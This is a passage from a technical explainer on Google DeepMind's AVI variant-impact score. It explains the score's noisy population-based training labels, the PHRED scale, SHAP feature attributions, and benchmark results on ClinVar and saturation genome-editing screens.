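| Accessibility | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
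| Conservation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Constant | – | – | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

For variant A, the fixed part is (1.0 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.9) − 1.0 = 0.28. The network's part is (1.5 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.9) + 0.2 = 2.04. Variant A has no indel adjustment, so its raw score is the sum of the two parts, 2.32.

For variant B, the same steps give −0.12 and 0.51, which add up to a raw score of 0.39. With the fixed part alone, the two variants would differ by only 0.40. They differ by 1.93 because the network also gives splicing a much lower weight at the poorly conserved position.

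Variant A's score corresponds to a probability of 0.91. If A is rare in gnomAD, the loss is 0.09. If A is common, the loss is 2.41, and the optimizer shifts the weights so that variants with similar inputs score lower. If the other five models score A at 2.1, 2.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.5, its final raw AVI score is the average of all six, 2.30.

### Why wrong labels need not ruin the ranking

Treating rare variants as impactful assumes that variants with large molecular effects tend to reduce the number of children people have, and that selection then keeps those variants rare. Both assumptions have many exceptions, so a large share of the labels are wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the errors add noise or bias.

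Errors are noise if the mislabelled variants have the same kinds of inputs as correctly labelled ones. Suppose that 10% of rare variants and 1% of common variants are truly impactful (these figures are invented too). Let r be how many times more often a particular set of inputs occurs among impactful variants than among harmless ones. With equal numbers of rare and common variants, the odds that a variant with those inputs is rare are

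(0.10r + 0.90) / (0.01r + 0.99).

These odds always rise with r, from about 0.9 when r is 0 to exactly 1 when r is 1 and about 5.5 when r is 100. So a model that learned them correctly would rank variants correctly by probable impact, even though 90% of its "proxy impactful" labels were wrong.

Noise makes learning harder. In this example, even a perfect detector of impactful variants would have an AUC of only 0.545 at telling rare variants from common ones, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model needs many examples to learn such a weak signal, and gnomAD can provide them. The noise would also make AVI's accuracy on its training task a poor guide to how well it finds impactful variants.

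Labelling errors bias the model if the mislabelled variants have distinctive inputs. The model then learns the wrong odds for those inputs, and more data of the same kind will not correct them.

### Harmless variants that are rare

Every child is born with roughly 70 new mutations, most of them harmless. Each mutation begins as a single copy. If only chance affects how common it becomes, the probability that it will ever reach a given frequency is its starting frequency divided by that frequency. In a population with 20,000 chromosomes, a new harmless mutation starts at 1/20,000 and has a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 0.001. In today's much larger population, the chance is far smaller. Most harmless variants in gnomAD therefore stay rare and fall in the "proxy impactful" class.

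These errors are mostly noise, because rare harmless variants generally have the same kinds of inputs as harmless variants that have drifted to higher frequencies. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem by calling their labels proxies. Their matching removes the most obvious source of bias, the difference in mutation rates between sequence contexts.

Some bias probably remains, partly because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. When selection removes a harmful variant from the population, it also removes harmless variants nearby on the same chromosome. Harmless variants near important DNA are therefore rarer than those elsewhere. They also tend to have high values for PhastCons, which measures conservation over a stretch of DNA, so AVI may give conservation too much weight.

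### Harmful variants that are common

Recessive diseases are a difficulty because a person needs two faulty copies of a gene to fall ill. Carriers with one faulty copy are healthy and pass the variant on. Selection acts only on the few people with two faulty copies, so a recessive variant can become more common than one that does harm in a single copy.

Population genetics gives a rough estimate of how common a harmful variant can become. Let μ be the rate at which new mutations create the variant, about 1 in 100 million per generation for a typical SNV, and let k be the fraction by which the variant reduces a person's number of children. New mutations and selection balance when the variant's frequency is about μ/k if one copy causes the harm, or about √(μ/k) if two copies are needed.

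| Effect of the variant | Expected frequency | AVI training label |
|---|---|---|
| One copy reduces the number of children by 1% | 0.000001 | Proxy impactful |
| Two copies are fatal in childhood, one is harmless | 0.0001 | Proxy impactful |
| Two copies reduce the number of children by 1%, one is harmless | 0.001 | On the borderline |

By this estimate, a typical SNV that causes a fatal recessive disease should stay well below AVI's cut-off, so the objection applies mainly to mild recessive variants. Important exceptions exist because real frequencies also depend on chance and on any benefit to carriers. The most common cause of cystic fibrosis, a three-letter deletion in the gene *CFTR*, is on more than 1% of chromosomes in people of European ancestry, so AVI's training rule puts it in the neutral class.

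Population data reveal less about diseases that begin late in life, because most patients have children before they become ill. About 3% to 4% of African Americans carry a missense variant in the gene *TTR*, usually called V142I, that can cause heart failure in old age. Selection has done little to reduce its frequency, and it too counts as neutral.

The sickle cell variant is severely harmful in two copies, but one copy protects against malaria. In parts of Africa where malaria is widespread, more than 10% of chromosomes carry it. Using the highest frequency among ancestry groups makes it more likely that a harmful variant like this one will count as neutral, since it has to be common in only one group. An overall average would instead count many harmless variants as impactful because they are common only in a smaller group.

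Each such variant has almost no influence on training because it is one example in a very large set. AVI calculates the *TTR* variant's score from its 18 inputs, which do not include its frequency or training label. Since no input identifies the gene or the age at which a disease begins, AVI cannot learn that variants in *TTR* are neutral. The wrong label slightly lowers the scores of all variants with similar inputs, so the effect is closer to noise than to bias.

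AlphaMissense's developers trained it on similar labels, treating variants that are common in humans or other primates as benign. A common but harmful missense variant may therefore introduce error into AVI in two ways, through its label in AVI's training data and through its AlphaMissense score. Switzerland Omics describes no step in AVI's training that corrects for recessive inheritance, late onset or protection against infection.

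The bias is probably greatest for regulatory variants with modest effects. Many of the variants that raise the risk of common diseases are themselves common, and most are non-coding. One example is rs6983267, the variant near *MYC* that the ARGUS developers examined. Geneticists have linked it to bowel cancer, and about half of chromosomes in people of European ancestry carry each version. For variants like this, AVI's inputs often show a moderate change in accessibility or gene expression and no damage to a protein. If many of these variants are in the neutral class, AVI will learn to give such changes little weight.

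Whether this is a fault depends on what "impact" means. Google DeepMind describes AVI as a single number for the impact of each variant. The training labels reflect one kind of impact, a reduction in the number of surviving children. A variant can have a large molecular effect without reducing that number. In much of West and Central Africa, most people have a promoter variant that stops red blood cells from making a protein called Duffy. The variant disrupts a transcription factor's binding site, the sort of change AlphaGenome should detect, but it causes little or no illness and protects against one form of malaria. A researcher looking for serious inherited disease would want it ranked low, but one studying how promoters work would want it ranked high.

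### Clinical labels and simulated variants

Cheng and colleagues trained AVI on population data rather than on variants that clinical laboratories have judged pathogenic or benign. Clinical labels are closer to what a doctor wants to know, and they would put the sickle cell and *TTR* variants in the right class. But there are far fewer of them, and most concern coding DNA or standard splice sites in well-studied genes. A model trained on them would have few examples from enhancers, where geneticists most need help. It might also learn which kinds of variants laboratories tend to study and judge.

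Clinical labels also depend partly on frequency. ClaudSkills notes that, under the default rule in clinical guidelines, a frequency above 5% in an ancestry group is strong evidence that a variant is benign, while absence from gnomAD is weak evidence of harm. Laboratories may also use scores from older prediction programs, so a new model trained on their judgements could partly learn to imitate those programs. Switzerland Omics considers it an advantage that AVI did not train on clinical labels. However, AVI's population labels and clinical judgements both use frequency data, so AVI is not fully independent of those judgements, which complicates testing it on ClinVar.

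CADD also avoids clinical labels but uses a different comparison. Its harmless class consists of changes that arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages split and that almost all humans now carry. Its other class consists of mutations simulated at realistic rates. Selection has had millions of years to remove harmful changes from the first class but has never acted on the simulated mutations.

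CADD's simulated class has a clear advantage because it can include variants so harmful that no living person carries them, which AVI's training set almost entirely lacks. CADD also largely avoids the problem of harmful but common variants. The sickle cell, *CFTR* and *TTR* variants are far from universal, so none of them is in its harmless class. However, like AVI's "proxy impactful" class, CADD's simulated class consists mostly of harmless variants.

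Both of AVI's classes consist of real variants from living people, which gives it an advantage over CADD. CADD's developers have to simulate mutation accurately, or the model may learn to recognize flaws in the simulation. Cheng and colleagues only have to match the rare and common variants so that they are comparable. Most rare variants arose within the past few thousand years, so AVI's labels also reflect more recent selection and can capture harm in DNA that became important only recently in human evolution. CADD's much longer timescale is better for detecting slight harm, which may take many thousands of generations to affect a variant's frequency.

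## What an AVI value means and how it is broken down

Cheng and colleagues published two AVI values for every SNV, and Switzerland Omics says the 88.5-gigabyte table contains both. The raw AVI score is the average output of the six models and has no upper or lower limit. The PHRED-scaled AVI score gives the raw score's rank among all possible SNVs. A separate 283.9-gigabyte file shows how much each of the model's inputs contributes to each score.

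### The PHRED scale

The formula for the scaled score is

P = −10 × log₁₀(R / N),

where N is the number of possible SNVs, about 9 billion, and R is the number whose raw score is at least as high as the variant's. If 45 million SNVs score as high or higher, R / N is 0.005. The logarithm of 0.005 is −2.3, so the scaled score is 23.

| PHRED-scaled score | Share of possible SNVs at or above it | Number of SNVs |
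|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 900 million |
| 20 | 1% | 90 million |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 900,000 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 90,000 |

For every 10-point increase in AVI score, only a tenth as many variants score at or above that level. Scores run from 0 for the lowest-ranked SNV to about 99.5 for the highest. Half of all SNVs score between 0 and 3, and the higher-ranked half is spread over the rest of the scale.

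Even a high score cutoff leaves many variants. A gene that spans 50,000 letters has 150,000 possible SNVs. If its scores were typical, 1,500 of them would score at least 20, and 150 would score at least 30.

The name comes from Phred, a 1990s program that estimated the chance that a sequencing machine had misread each letter of DNA. A Phred quality of 20 means a 1% chance of error. AVI uses the same logarithm, but the 1% is a share of a ranking, not a probability. Geneticists see sequencing qualities every day and could easily confuse the two.

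The conversion keeps the order of the variants but discards the distances between their raw scores. A raw difference of 0.1 may span hundreds of millions of variants where scores are crowded together, but only a few thousand near the top. The scaled score is easier to interpret, because a raw score of 1.2 means little unless the reader knows how other variants score. It would also keep its meaning if DeepMind retrained the model, whereas raw scores from two versions might not be comparable. CADD uses the same scale, so a CADD score of 20 also marks the top 1%, although the two tools may place quite different variants there.

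### One person's variants

These percentages may not apply to an individual patient's variants. Agentpedia (2026), a website about AI tools, suggests in its guide to the Atlas that clinicians who choose a cut-off can roughly predict how long a patient's list of variants will be. If the percentages did apply, a patient with 4 million variants would have 40,000 at AVI 20 or above and 4,000 at AVI 30 or above.

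The real numbers should be lower, because a person's variants are not a random sample of the 9 billion possible ones. Natural selection has removed many of the most harmful variants from the population. Most of a person's variants are also common, and Cheng and colleagues trained AVI to give lower scores to variants that resemble common ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient has 3.9 million common variants and 100,000 rare ones, and that 0.1% of the common variants and 0.8% of the rare ones score at least 20. The patient then has 3,900 + 800 = 4,700 variants at AVI 20 or above, about 0.12% of the total instead of 1%. If a laboratory discards the common variants first, 0.8% of the rest score that high. To find out how many variants will pass a threshold, a team has to count them in real genomes after applying its own filters.

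New mutations are closer to a random sample because selection has had almost no time to act on them. If each of a child's roughly 70 new mutations had a 1% chance of scoring 20 or more, about half of all children would be born with at least one such mutation. The true proportion will differ because some changes arise more often than others, but a new mutation with an AVI of 20 would not be unusual in a healthy child.

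### Why non-coding variants can rank low overall

The AVI scale ranks coding and non-coding variants together. Coding variants probably make up a much larger share of the top ranks than of all variants, because many of them are at conserved positions and also have a high AlphaMissense score or one of the flags for protein damage. The scores of non-coding variants depend only on AlphaGenome's predictions and conservation.

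Because the AVI ranks coding and non-coding SNVs together, it can make a good non-coding candidate look mediocre. Coding DNA is about 2% of the genome, so it has about 180 million possible SNVs, and non-coding DNA has the other 8.82 billion. An AVI of 17 marks the top 2% of all SNVs, which is also about 180 million variants. Suppose half of all coding SNVs, 90 million, rank that high. The other 90 million variants in the top 2% are then non-coding, and they make up only about 1% of non-coding SNVs. A non-coding variant with an AVI of 17 would therefore score about 20 if it were ranked only against other non-coding variants.

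A patient might have nine rare missense variants with scores between 22 and 30, and one variant in an intron (a stretch that the cell cuts out of the RNA) with a score of 17. The intron variant comes last in a combined list, but it may outrank thousands of other non-coding variants in the same genome. It may also be the best candidate left if the missense variants are all in genes that do not fit the patient's symptoms.

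Ranking the two groups separately makes such variants easier to notice, but it doesn't make them more likely to cause disease, because one of several thousand non-coding variants will rank first even if all of them are harmless.

### What the score does not measure

AVI does not provide a probability of disease. Switzerland Omics warns that an AVI of 20 does not mean a 99% probability that a variant is pathogenic. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a guide to software for looking up scores in the Atlas, describes AVI as a "pathogenicity-style number", a phrase that suggests such a probability.

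The invented patient above shows how much the two can differ. If exactly one variant causes the illness, and it is among the 4,700 that score at least 20, a variant picked at random from that group has a 1 in 4,700 chance of being the cause. If the cause is rare, discarding common variants improves the chance to 1 in 800. Symptoms, family history and knowledge of the gene, which are not part of the AVI score, can improve it much further.

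During training, the software calculates the probability that a variant belongs to the rare class. This is not the probability that the variant is harmful, since most rare variants are harmless.

The score also does not measure the size of a molecular effect. A tenth as many SNVs reach an AVI of 30 as reach 20, but a variant that scores 30 does not necessarily change gene expression more than one that scores 20, let alone ten times as much. For example, the Duffy promoter variant has an extreme molecular effect, but AVI could reasonably rank it below a variant that slightly weakens an essential protein.

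Researchers who want an effect size have to use AlphaGenome's own predictions, which also need careful interpretation. According to *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, the model's developers acknowledge that there is no calibrated threshold for a meaningful effect and that calibration may differ between classes of variants and kinds of measurement.

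AVI also does not estimate penetrance, the chance that a person who carries a variant falls ill. Penetrance depends on how many copies of the variant the person has, on age and often on other genes. For example, the sickle cell variant has a single AVI score, but people with two copies have a severe disease and people with one copy are usually healthy.

An AVI score is not a clinical classification. Laboratories classify a variant for a particular disease by combining evidence from patients, families, population data and experiments. They use five classes: benign, likely benign, of uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. A computed score can be at most one part of that evidence. AVI does not yet have even this role, as Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical use. The terms of use also forbid using Atlas scores in clinical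 decisions, according to Google DeepMind's FAQ.

### The unclear score of rs6983267

Readers also need to know whether an AVI value is raw or PHRED-scaled. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* reports an AVI score of 0.570 for rs6983267, a common variant near *MYC* linked to bowel cancer, and interprets it as "high predicted regulatory impact", but does not state which of the two values it is.

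If rs6983267's score of 0.570 is PHRED-scaled, about 88% of possible SNVs (10^(−0.057)), or some 7.9 billion, score at least as high. That would put rs6983267 in the lowest eighth of possible SNVs, and calling its score "high" would be wrong.

If 0.570 is a raw score, it corresponds to a training probability of about 0.64, or odds of 1.77 to 1 that the variant belongs to the rare class. The variant could still rank high, because the labels are so noisy that even strong evidence of harm moves the odds only a little. With the invented shares from the earlier example, in which 10% of rare variants and 1% of common ones are truly impactful, odds of 1.77 would mean that the variant's inputs are about ten times as typical of impactful variants as of harmless ones. Its rank depends on how many of the other 9 billion SNVs have a raw score above 0.570, which the ARGUS paper does not report.

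The documentation does not give the scale of the AVI score. The ARGUS developers obtained the score with version 0.9.0 of DeepMind's software kit. Google DeepMind's guide to variant scoring describes a "raw_score" column for AlphaGenome's effect predictions, but not for AVI. Zitnik Lab's tools use the same kit and return the AVI score by default, but their guide does not give the scale either.

A third possible reading is that 0.570 is a quantile score, but there is no particular reason to think that AVI has these, since Google DeepMind's FAQ describes them only for AlphaGenome's own scores. The first AlphaGenome model also reports quantile scores, which compare a variant's predicted effect with those of common variants. On such a scale, 0.570 would mean that rs6983267 ranks above 57% of the comparison variants, slightly above the median.

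The raw reading seems the most likely. AlphaGenome predicted a change of up to 0.463 in the binding of the transcription factor FOXA1, the largest among the four factors that the ARGUS developers examined. Laboratory data also support an effect on FOXA1, which bound more often to the reference DNA than to the altered version across 15 experiments, a statistically significant difference. The variant also lies in DNA with the chemical marks of an enhancer. Most possible SNVs are in DNA with no such activity, so it would be surprising if seven out of eight ranked above this one. Still, this is an inference from biology, and AVI may give moderate regulatory changes little weight because many common variants cause them.

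Anyone with the full table can check whether the scores are PHRED-scaled, since it has both values for rs6983267. A user of the software kit could also request scores for a few thousand random SNVs. A single negative score would rule out the PHRED scale, which starts at 0. If the scores were PHRED-scaled, about half would be below 3 and about a tenth above 10.

Clear labels would prevent the problem. Kircher Lab's *column annotations* describes the output of CADD-SV, a relative of CADD for large changes such as long deletions and duplications. The output has separate columns for the raw and scaled scores, and the scaled column has "PHRED" in its name.

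AVI also uses conservation, so a non-coding variant can score high without a strong predicted effect on gene regulation. Even a top rank would therefore not justify the word "regulatory" in the ARGUS paper's interpretation. The feature attributions can show whether a variant scored high without such an effect.

### How SHAP divides a score

The attributions come from a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It is based on a proposal that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team among its members. In AVI the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the variant's score and a baseline:

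score = baseline + attribution 1 + attribution 2 + … + attribution 18.

The baseline is the model's average score over a set of comparison variants. An input's attribution is positive if the input raised the variant's score relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered the score.

Dividing the difference among the inputs is complicated because the amount one input adds can depend on the others. For example, a change in splicing can add more to the AVI score at a conserved position than elsewhere, so part of the score comes from splicing and conservation jointly. SHAP has to divide that part between the two.

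The software first averages the model's output over input values taken entirely from the comparison variants. It then sets the inputs to the variant's own values one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. The table gives invented results for a model with two inputs.

| Inputs set to the variant's own values | Average raw score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.2 |
| Splicing only | 0.8 |
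| Conservation only | 0.2 |
| Both | 2.0 |

If splicing comes first, it raises the score from −0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 1.0. Conservation then raises it to 2.0, a gain of 1.2. In the opposite order, conservation adds only 0.4 and splicing adds 1.8. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

- splicing: (1.0 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.4
- conservation: (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8

The baseline and the two attributions add up to the variant's score: −0.2 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.0.

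With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. The 16 biological inputs alone have about 21 trillion orders, but the gain from an input depends only on which inputs came before it and not on their sequence. That leaves 65,536 combinations of inputs to evaluate. In general, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over all possible sets S. The term f(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the variant's own values. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, that share is always one half, as in the example.

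AVI's formula adds up weights multiplied by inputs, and SHAP is used to break down the total because the individual products would be misleading. When a conserved position raises the weight on splicing, the whole increase would appear under splicing, although conservation caused it. SHAP splits the increase between splicing and conservation.

The attributions presumably add up to the raw score, since that is the model's output. They cannot be converted individually into PHRED points. A raw-score increase of 1.4 might move one variant from AVI 5 to AVI 15 and another from AVI 25 to AVI 28, depending on how many other SNVs have raw scores within the range each variant crosses.

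### What an attribution shows

An attribution explains the model's output. A large splicing attribution means the score is high partly because AlphaGenome predicted a change in splicing. The attribution would be just as large if that prediction were wrong and the cell spliced the RNA normally.

An attribution measures how much an input contributed to the AVI score, not how large the predicted disruption is. So it is not quite right to say, as Google DeepMind does, that the attributions highlight the molecular processes each variant is predicted to disrupt most. If AVI gives changes in accessibility little weight, a variant could have a large predicted effect on accessibility but a small accessibility attribution. Conversely, a modest change in splicing may receive a large attribution at a conserved position.

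The attributions also lack any details that are missing from AVI's inputs. A splicing attribution of 1.4 does not identify the gene, the tissue or the splice site. Those details are in AlphaGenome's predictions, and a researcher can use the attribution to decide which of them to open first. A conservation attribution gives less to follow up, because it shows only that evolution has preserved the position, not why.

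An input's attribution also depends on which variants are used for comparison. If the score rises by the same amount as conservation, with no interactions, and a variant's position has a conservation value of 0.9, then conservation receives an attribution of 0.8 when the comparison variants average 0.1. If the comparison variants are all in coding DNA and average 0.8, conservation receives only 0.1 for the same variant. An attribution near zero can therefore mean that an input's value is typical of the comparison group, rather than that the input is absent or unimportant.

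Despite these limits, the attributions can be biologically informative. When DeepMind and its partners screened variants in the gene *DNM1*, the splicing attribution was as good as AlphaGenome's own splicing score at identifying variants that altered splicing. This result depends on AlphaGenome predicting splicing well, so it is weak evidence about attributions for enhancers or chromatin.

### When inputs overlap

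SHAP is hardest to interpret when inputs are correlated, and several of AVI's inputs are, including conservation and splicing. Nearly all introns begin with the letters GT and end with AG. Evolution has preserved these letters because most changes to them are harmful. Variants with a large predicted effect on splicing therefore tend to be at conserved positions.

One difficulty arises during training. Imagine two inputs, X and Y, that are always equal. A model that calculates 2X gives exactly the same scores as one that calculates 2Y or X + Y, so the training data cannot show which is right. For a variant where both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the usual form of SHAP gives these attributions:

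| Model | Attribution of X | Attribution of Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2Y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X + Y | 1 | 1 | 2 |

DNase-seq and ATAC-seq are nearly duplicate inputs, as are the two conservation measures, so the way AVI splits the attribution within each pair may be partly arbitrary. Averaging six models makes the split more stable but no more meaningful. The total for a pair is more reliable than either part, so it makes sense to add the DNase-seq and ATAC-seq attributions and treat the sum as the contribution of chromatin accessibility.

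Another difficulty is that the usual form of SHAP fills in the inputs it has not yet set with values from the comparison variants, without regard to the inputs already set. This can produce combinations that rarely occur in nature, such as a destroyed splice site at a position that varies freely among mammals. The model's training data contains few such combinations, so its output for them may be unreliable, but SHAP still uses that output to calculate the attributions.

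The alternative is to draw values for the remaining inputs only from variants that resemble the one in question on the inputs already set. This avoids unrealistic combinations but can give credit to an input that the model does not use. For the model 2X, setting Y to 1 means that X must also be 1, so the expected score rises from 0 to 2 before X has been set. X and Y then receive 1 each, although the model uses only X. Switzerland Omics and Google DeepMind do not specify which form Cheng and colleagues used.

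This affects how much weight a researcher should give two attributions that agree. In the worked example, splicing received 1.4 and conservation 0.8. The position may be conserved only because it is part of a splice site, in which case both attributions reflect the same fact and are not separate reasons to suspect the variant. Adding them together, as with DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, would not help, because the researcher wants to know whether there is a specific mechanism to test.

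Comparing the three possible SNVs at a position can help show how much of a score comes from conservation, because all three have the same conservation values. Suppose G>A has a raw score of 2.0 and a strong predicted effect on splicing, while G>C and G>T score 0.1 and have no predicted effect on splicing. Conservation alone cannot explain the gap of 1.9, although it may have increased the weight on splicing. If all three SNVs scored about 2.0 and only one had a predicted effect on splicing, that prediction would explain little of the score.

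## How well the score ranks variants with known effects

Cheng and colleagues tested the AVI score on variants with known effects, using laboratories' classifications in ClinVar and results from experiments on edited cells. In their abstract, they claim "state-of-the-art performance across diverse benchmarks". AVI did not rank first on every benchmark, and Google DeepMind's announcement is slightly more careful, calling the score best in class on "many" of them.

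### What an AUPRC measures

The ClinVar results are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To calculate one, a researcher sorts the test variants by score and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of variants so far that are pathogenic, and recall is the share of all pathogenic variants found by then. The AUPRC is the average precision over the whole range of recall.

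Suppose a list has ten variants, and the three pathogenic ones are in first, third and sixth place. Precision is 1/1 in first place, 2/3 in third and 3/6 in sixth. The average of these, 0.72, is the AUPRC. A perfect ranking would put the pathogenic variants in the first three places and have an AUPRC of 1.

If a score is no better than guessing, its precision stays close to the share of pathogenic variants in the test set, so the AUPRC for guessing differs between sets. *IsoAlign* (2026), which describes a model that aligns DNA with protein sequences, uses a ClinVar set of SNVs near splice sites, with 7,028 pathogenic variants and 41,535 benign ones. Guessing would score about 0.14 on that set, so an AUPRC of 0.50 would be well above chance. On a set with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, guessing alone would score 0.50.

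Adding benign variants lowers the AUPRC even if the score separates the two groups just as well. The table shows this for a hypothetical cut-off that flags 80% of 1,000 pathogenic variants and 5% of the benign ones.

| Benign variants in the set | Pathogenic variants caught | Benign variants caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 14% |

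A laboratory that can run only a few experiments needs high precision, because otherwise most of them will be wasted. But an AUPRC of 0.76 on ClinVar does not mean that 76% of a patient's high-scoring variants are harmful, because harmful variants are far rarer in a patient's genome than in ClinVar.

### Results on ClinVar

The ClinVar test compares variants that laboratories have called pathogenic with variants they have called benign. Agentpedia lists AVI's AUPRC for five classes of SNV, along with the best competing score in each class. GPN-Star-V was trained on an alignment of vertebrate genomes, and GPN-Star-M on an alignment of mammalian genomes.

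| Class | What the variant changes | AVI | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | A stretch that the cell cuts out of the RNA | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star-V) |
| Synonymous | A triplet, but not the amino acid it specifies | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD v1.7) |
| 3′ UTR | The part of the RNA after the protein's stop signal | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star-M) |
| Protein-altering | The protein itself | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star-V) |
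| 5′ UTR | The part of the RNA before the protein's start signal | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star-V) |

UTR stands for untranslated region, a stretch of the finished RNA that does not encode protein.

The two scores in each row can be compared directly because they rank the same class of variants. Comparing rows is riskier, since AVI's 0.26 for 5′ UTR variants may be low partly because few of them were pathogenic. Agentpedia and Switzerland Omics do not report how many variants each class had, but the competing scores give a rough upper limit on the share that were pathogenic, because guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to that share. If GPN-Star-M did no worse than guessing on the 3′ UTR variants, at most about 18% of them were pathogenic, and AVI's 0.50 is at least 2.8 times what guessing would achieve. The AUPRC of 0.90 for protein-altering variants is harder to judge, because by the same reasoning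 up to 86% of them could be pathogenic.

AVI leads by the most in variant classes where harmful variants usually act on the RNA. Most known pathogenic variants in introns disrupt splicing, and so do most synonymous variants that cause disease. AlphaGenome predicts splicing directly. GPN-Star detects letters that are unexpected at their position, so it can miss a false splice site that arises where several letters have persisted through evolution.

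In the 3′ UTR, some harmful variants damage the signal that marks where an RNA copy ends. Such variants in the haemoglobin genes cause thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. One of AVI's ten AlphaGenome features covers this process, which may explain part of AVI's lead. Other 3′ UTR variants affect how long the RNA lasts or how much protein the cell makes from it, and AVI has no feature for protein output.

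This gap probably matters more in the 5′ UTR. The cell's protein-making machinery scans this region for the start signal, and a variant can create a false start signal before the real one. The cell may then make much less protein from the same amount of RNA. AlphaGenome predicts effects on RNA but not on how much protein is made from it, and AVI's flag for lost start signals does not cover new ones. However, GPN-Star-V's lead of 0.01 is too small to matter. If the class had 100 pathogenic variants, moving one of them from the top of AVI's list to the bottom would lower its AUPRC by about that much.

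For protein-altering variants, Agentpedia attributes the small margin to AlphaMissense and conservation, which already provided most of the signal. The class may also mix missense variants with early stop signals, which are more often harmful. Unlike GPN-Star, AVI has a flag for early stops, so some of the 0.04 margin could come from distinguishing these two kinds of variant, which the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor does without machine learning.

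### What the ClinVar comparison leaves out

AVI's lead over GPN-Star-V on intronic variants, 0.76 to 0.44, is hard to interpret because a geneticist would normally use a tool designed for splicing, such as SpliceAI or Pangolin. Agentpedia's table does not show whether the ClinVar comparison included them. If it did not, a laboratory that already uses SpliceAI might gain far less than the scores suggest, since both tools came within 0.004 of AVI's splicing attribution in DeepMind and its partners' laboratory screen of *DNM1*. If it did, both scored no higher than 0.44, which would be surprising because most of the known harm from intronic variants comes from splicing.

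All five classes also lie within genes, so none covers enhancers far from a gene, and ClinVar classifies few variants in such enhancers. An intronic class can include variants in enhancers inside introns, but most of its pathogenic variants probably affect splicing. The abstract's claim of better prioritization of harmful non-coding variants is therefore well supported for introns and the 3′ UTR, but much less so for the rest of the non-coding genome.

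ClinVar tests also leave out the hardest variants. *IsoAlign* excludes those with uncertain or conflicting interpretations, as is usual, because a test needs known answers to compare predictions with. Laboratories could classify the remaining variants, often because the evidence was unusually clear, but researchers consult AVI mainly for variants that lack such evidence. AVI could well be less accurate on those variants, and ClinVar tests cannot measure how much less.

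### Genome-editing screens

Saturation genome editing measures what variants do in cells, so it does not rely on clinical verdicts. Researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to introduce every possible SNV in part of a gene into a large population of cells, usually with one variant per cell. The variants sit in the gene's natural place in the genome, unlike those in a reporter experiment. Researchers typically choose a gene that the cells need to survive and a cell line with one copy of each chromosome, so no healthy second copy can compensate for a damaged one.

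Cells with a damaging variant die or divide slowly. The team sequences the mixed population near the start and again after a week or more, then compares each variant's share of the cells. If a variant falls from 0.1% of cells to 0.025%, its score is log₂(0.025/0.1), or −2. A harmless variant's score stays near 0.

Cheng and colleagues compared several computed scores with the measurements from ten of these screens. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between values. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

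ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. Suppose AVI ranks five variants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the experiment ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

According to Switzerland Omics, AVI had the highest correlation in eight of the ten screens. Its account does not include the correlations, so the size of AVI's lead is unclear. It also omits the genes and the scores that ranked highest in the other two screens.

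If AVI had one equally good competitor, it would lead in at least eight of ten screens by chance about 5% of the time. With five equally good competitors, that would happen about once in 50,000 times. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result if AVI had many competitors, but even a consistent lead can be too small to change which variants a laboratory picks.

Even if the correlations were known, they would need interpretation. Often most of the variants in a screen have no real effect on growth, so their measured order is mostly noise, and even a perfect score would have a correlation well below 1. Early stop signals can raise the correlation of any score that flags them, because they are easy to recognize and nearly always damaging in the screened genes. Separate results for missense, splice-site and synonymous variants would be more useful than one number per gene.

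Switzerland Omics describes the ten screens as "held-out", which normally means they were not used to build the model. This matters because Cheng and colleagues chose AVI's six component models from a larger set, and using the same ten screens to choose them would have given AVI an advantage over its competitors.

Published screens of this kind mostly cover exons and the few letters of intron beside them. They test how AVI handles protein damage and splicing, which involve AlphaMissense at least as much as AlphaGenome. They also measure growth in one cell line, so a variant that disrupts a gene only in neurons would look harmless. AlphaGenome's expression scores ranked variants poorly in reporter experiments on distant enhancers. Good results in exons do not show whether AVI ranks variants in distant enhancers any better.

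### Rare-disease benchmarks

Google DeepMind also claims best-in-class performance on rare-disease benchmarks, but its announcement does not give the results, the number of patients or the competing methods. The paper's abstract mentions one solved case of epileptic encephalopathy. Switzerland Omics and Agentpedia do not report a success rate across a group of patients.

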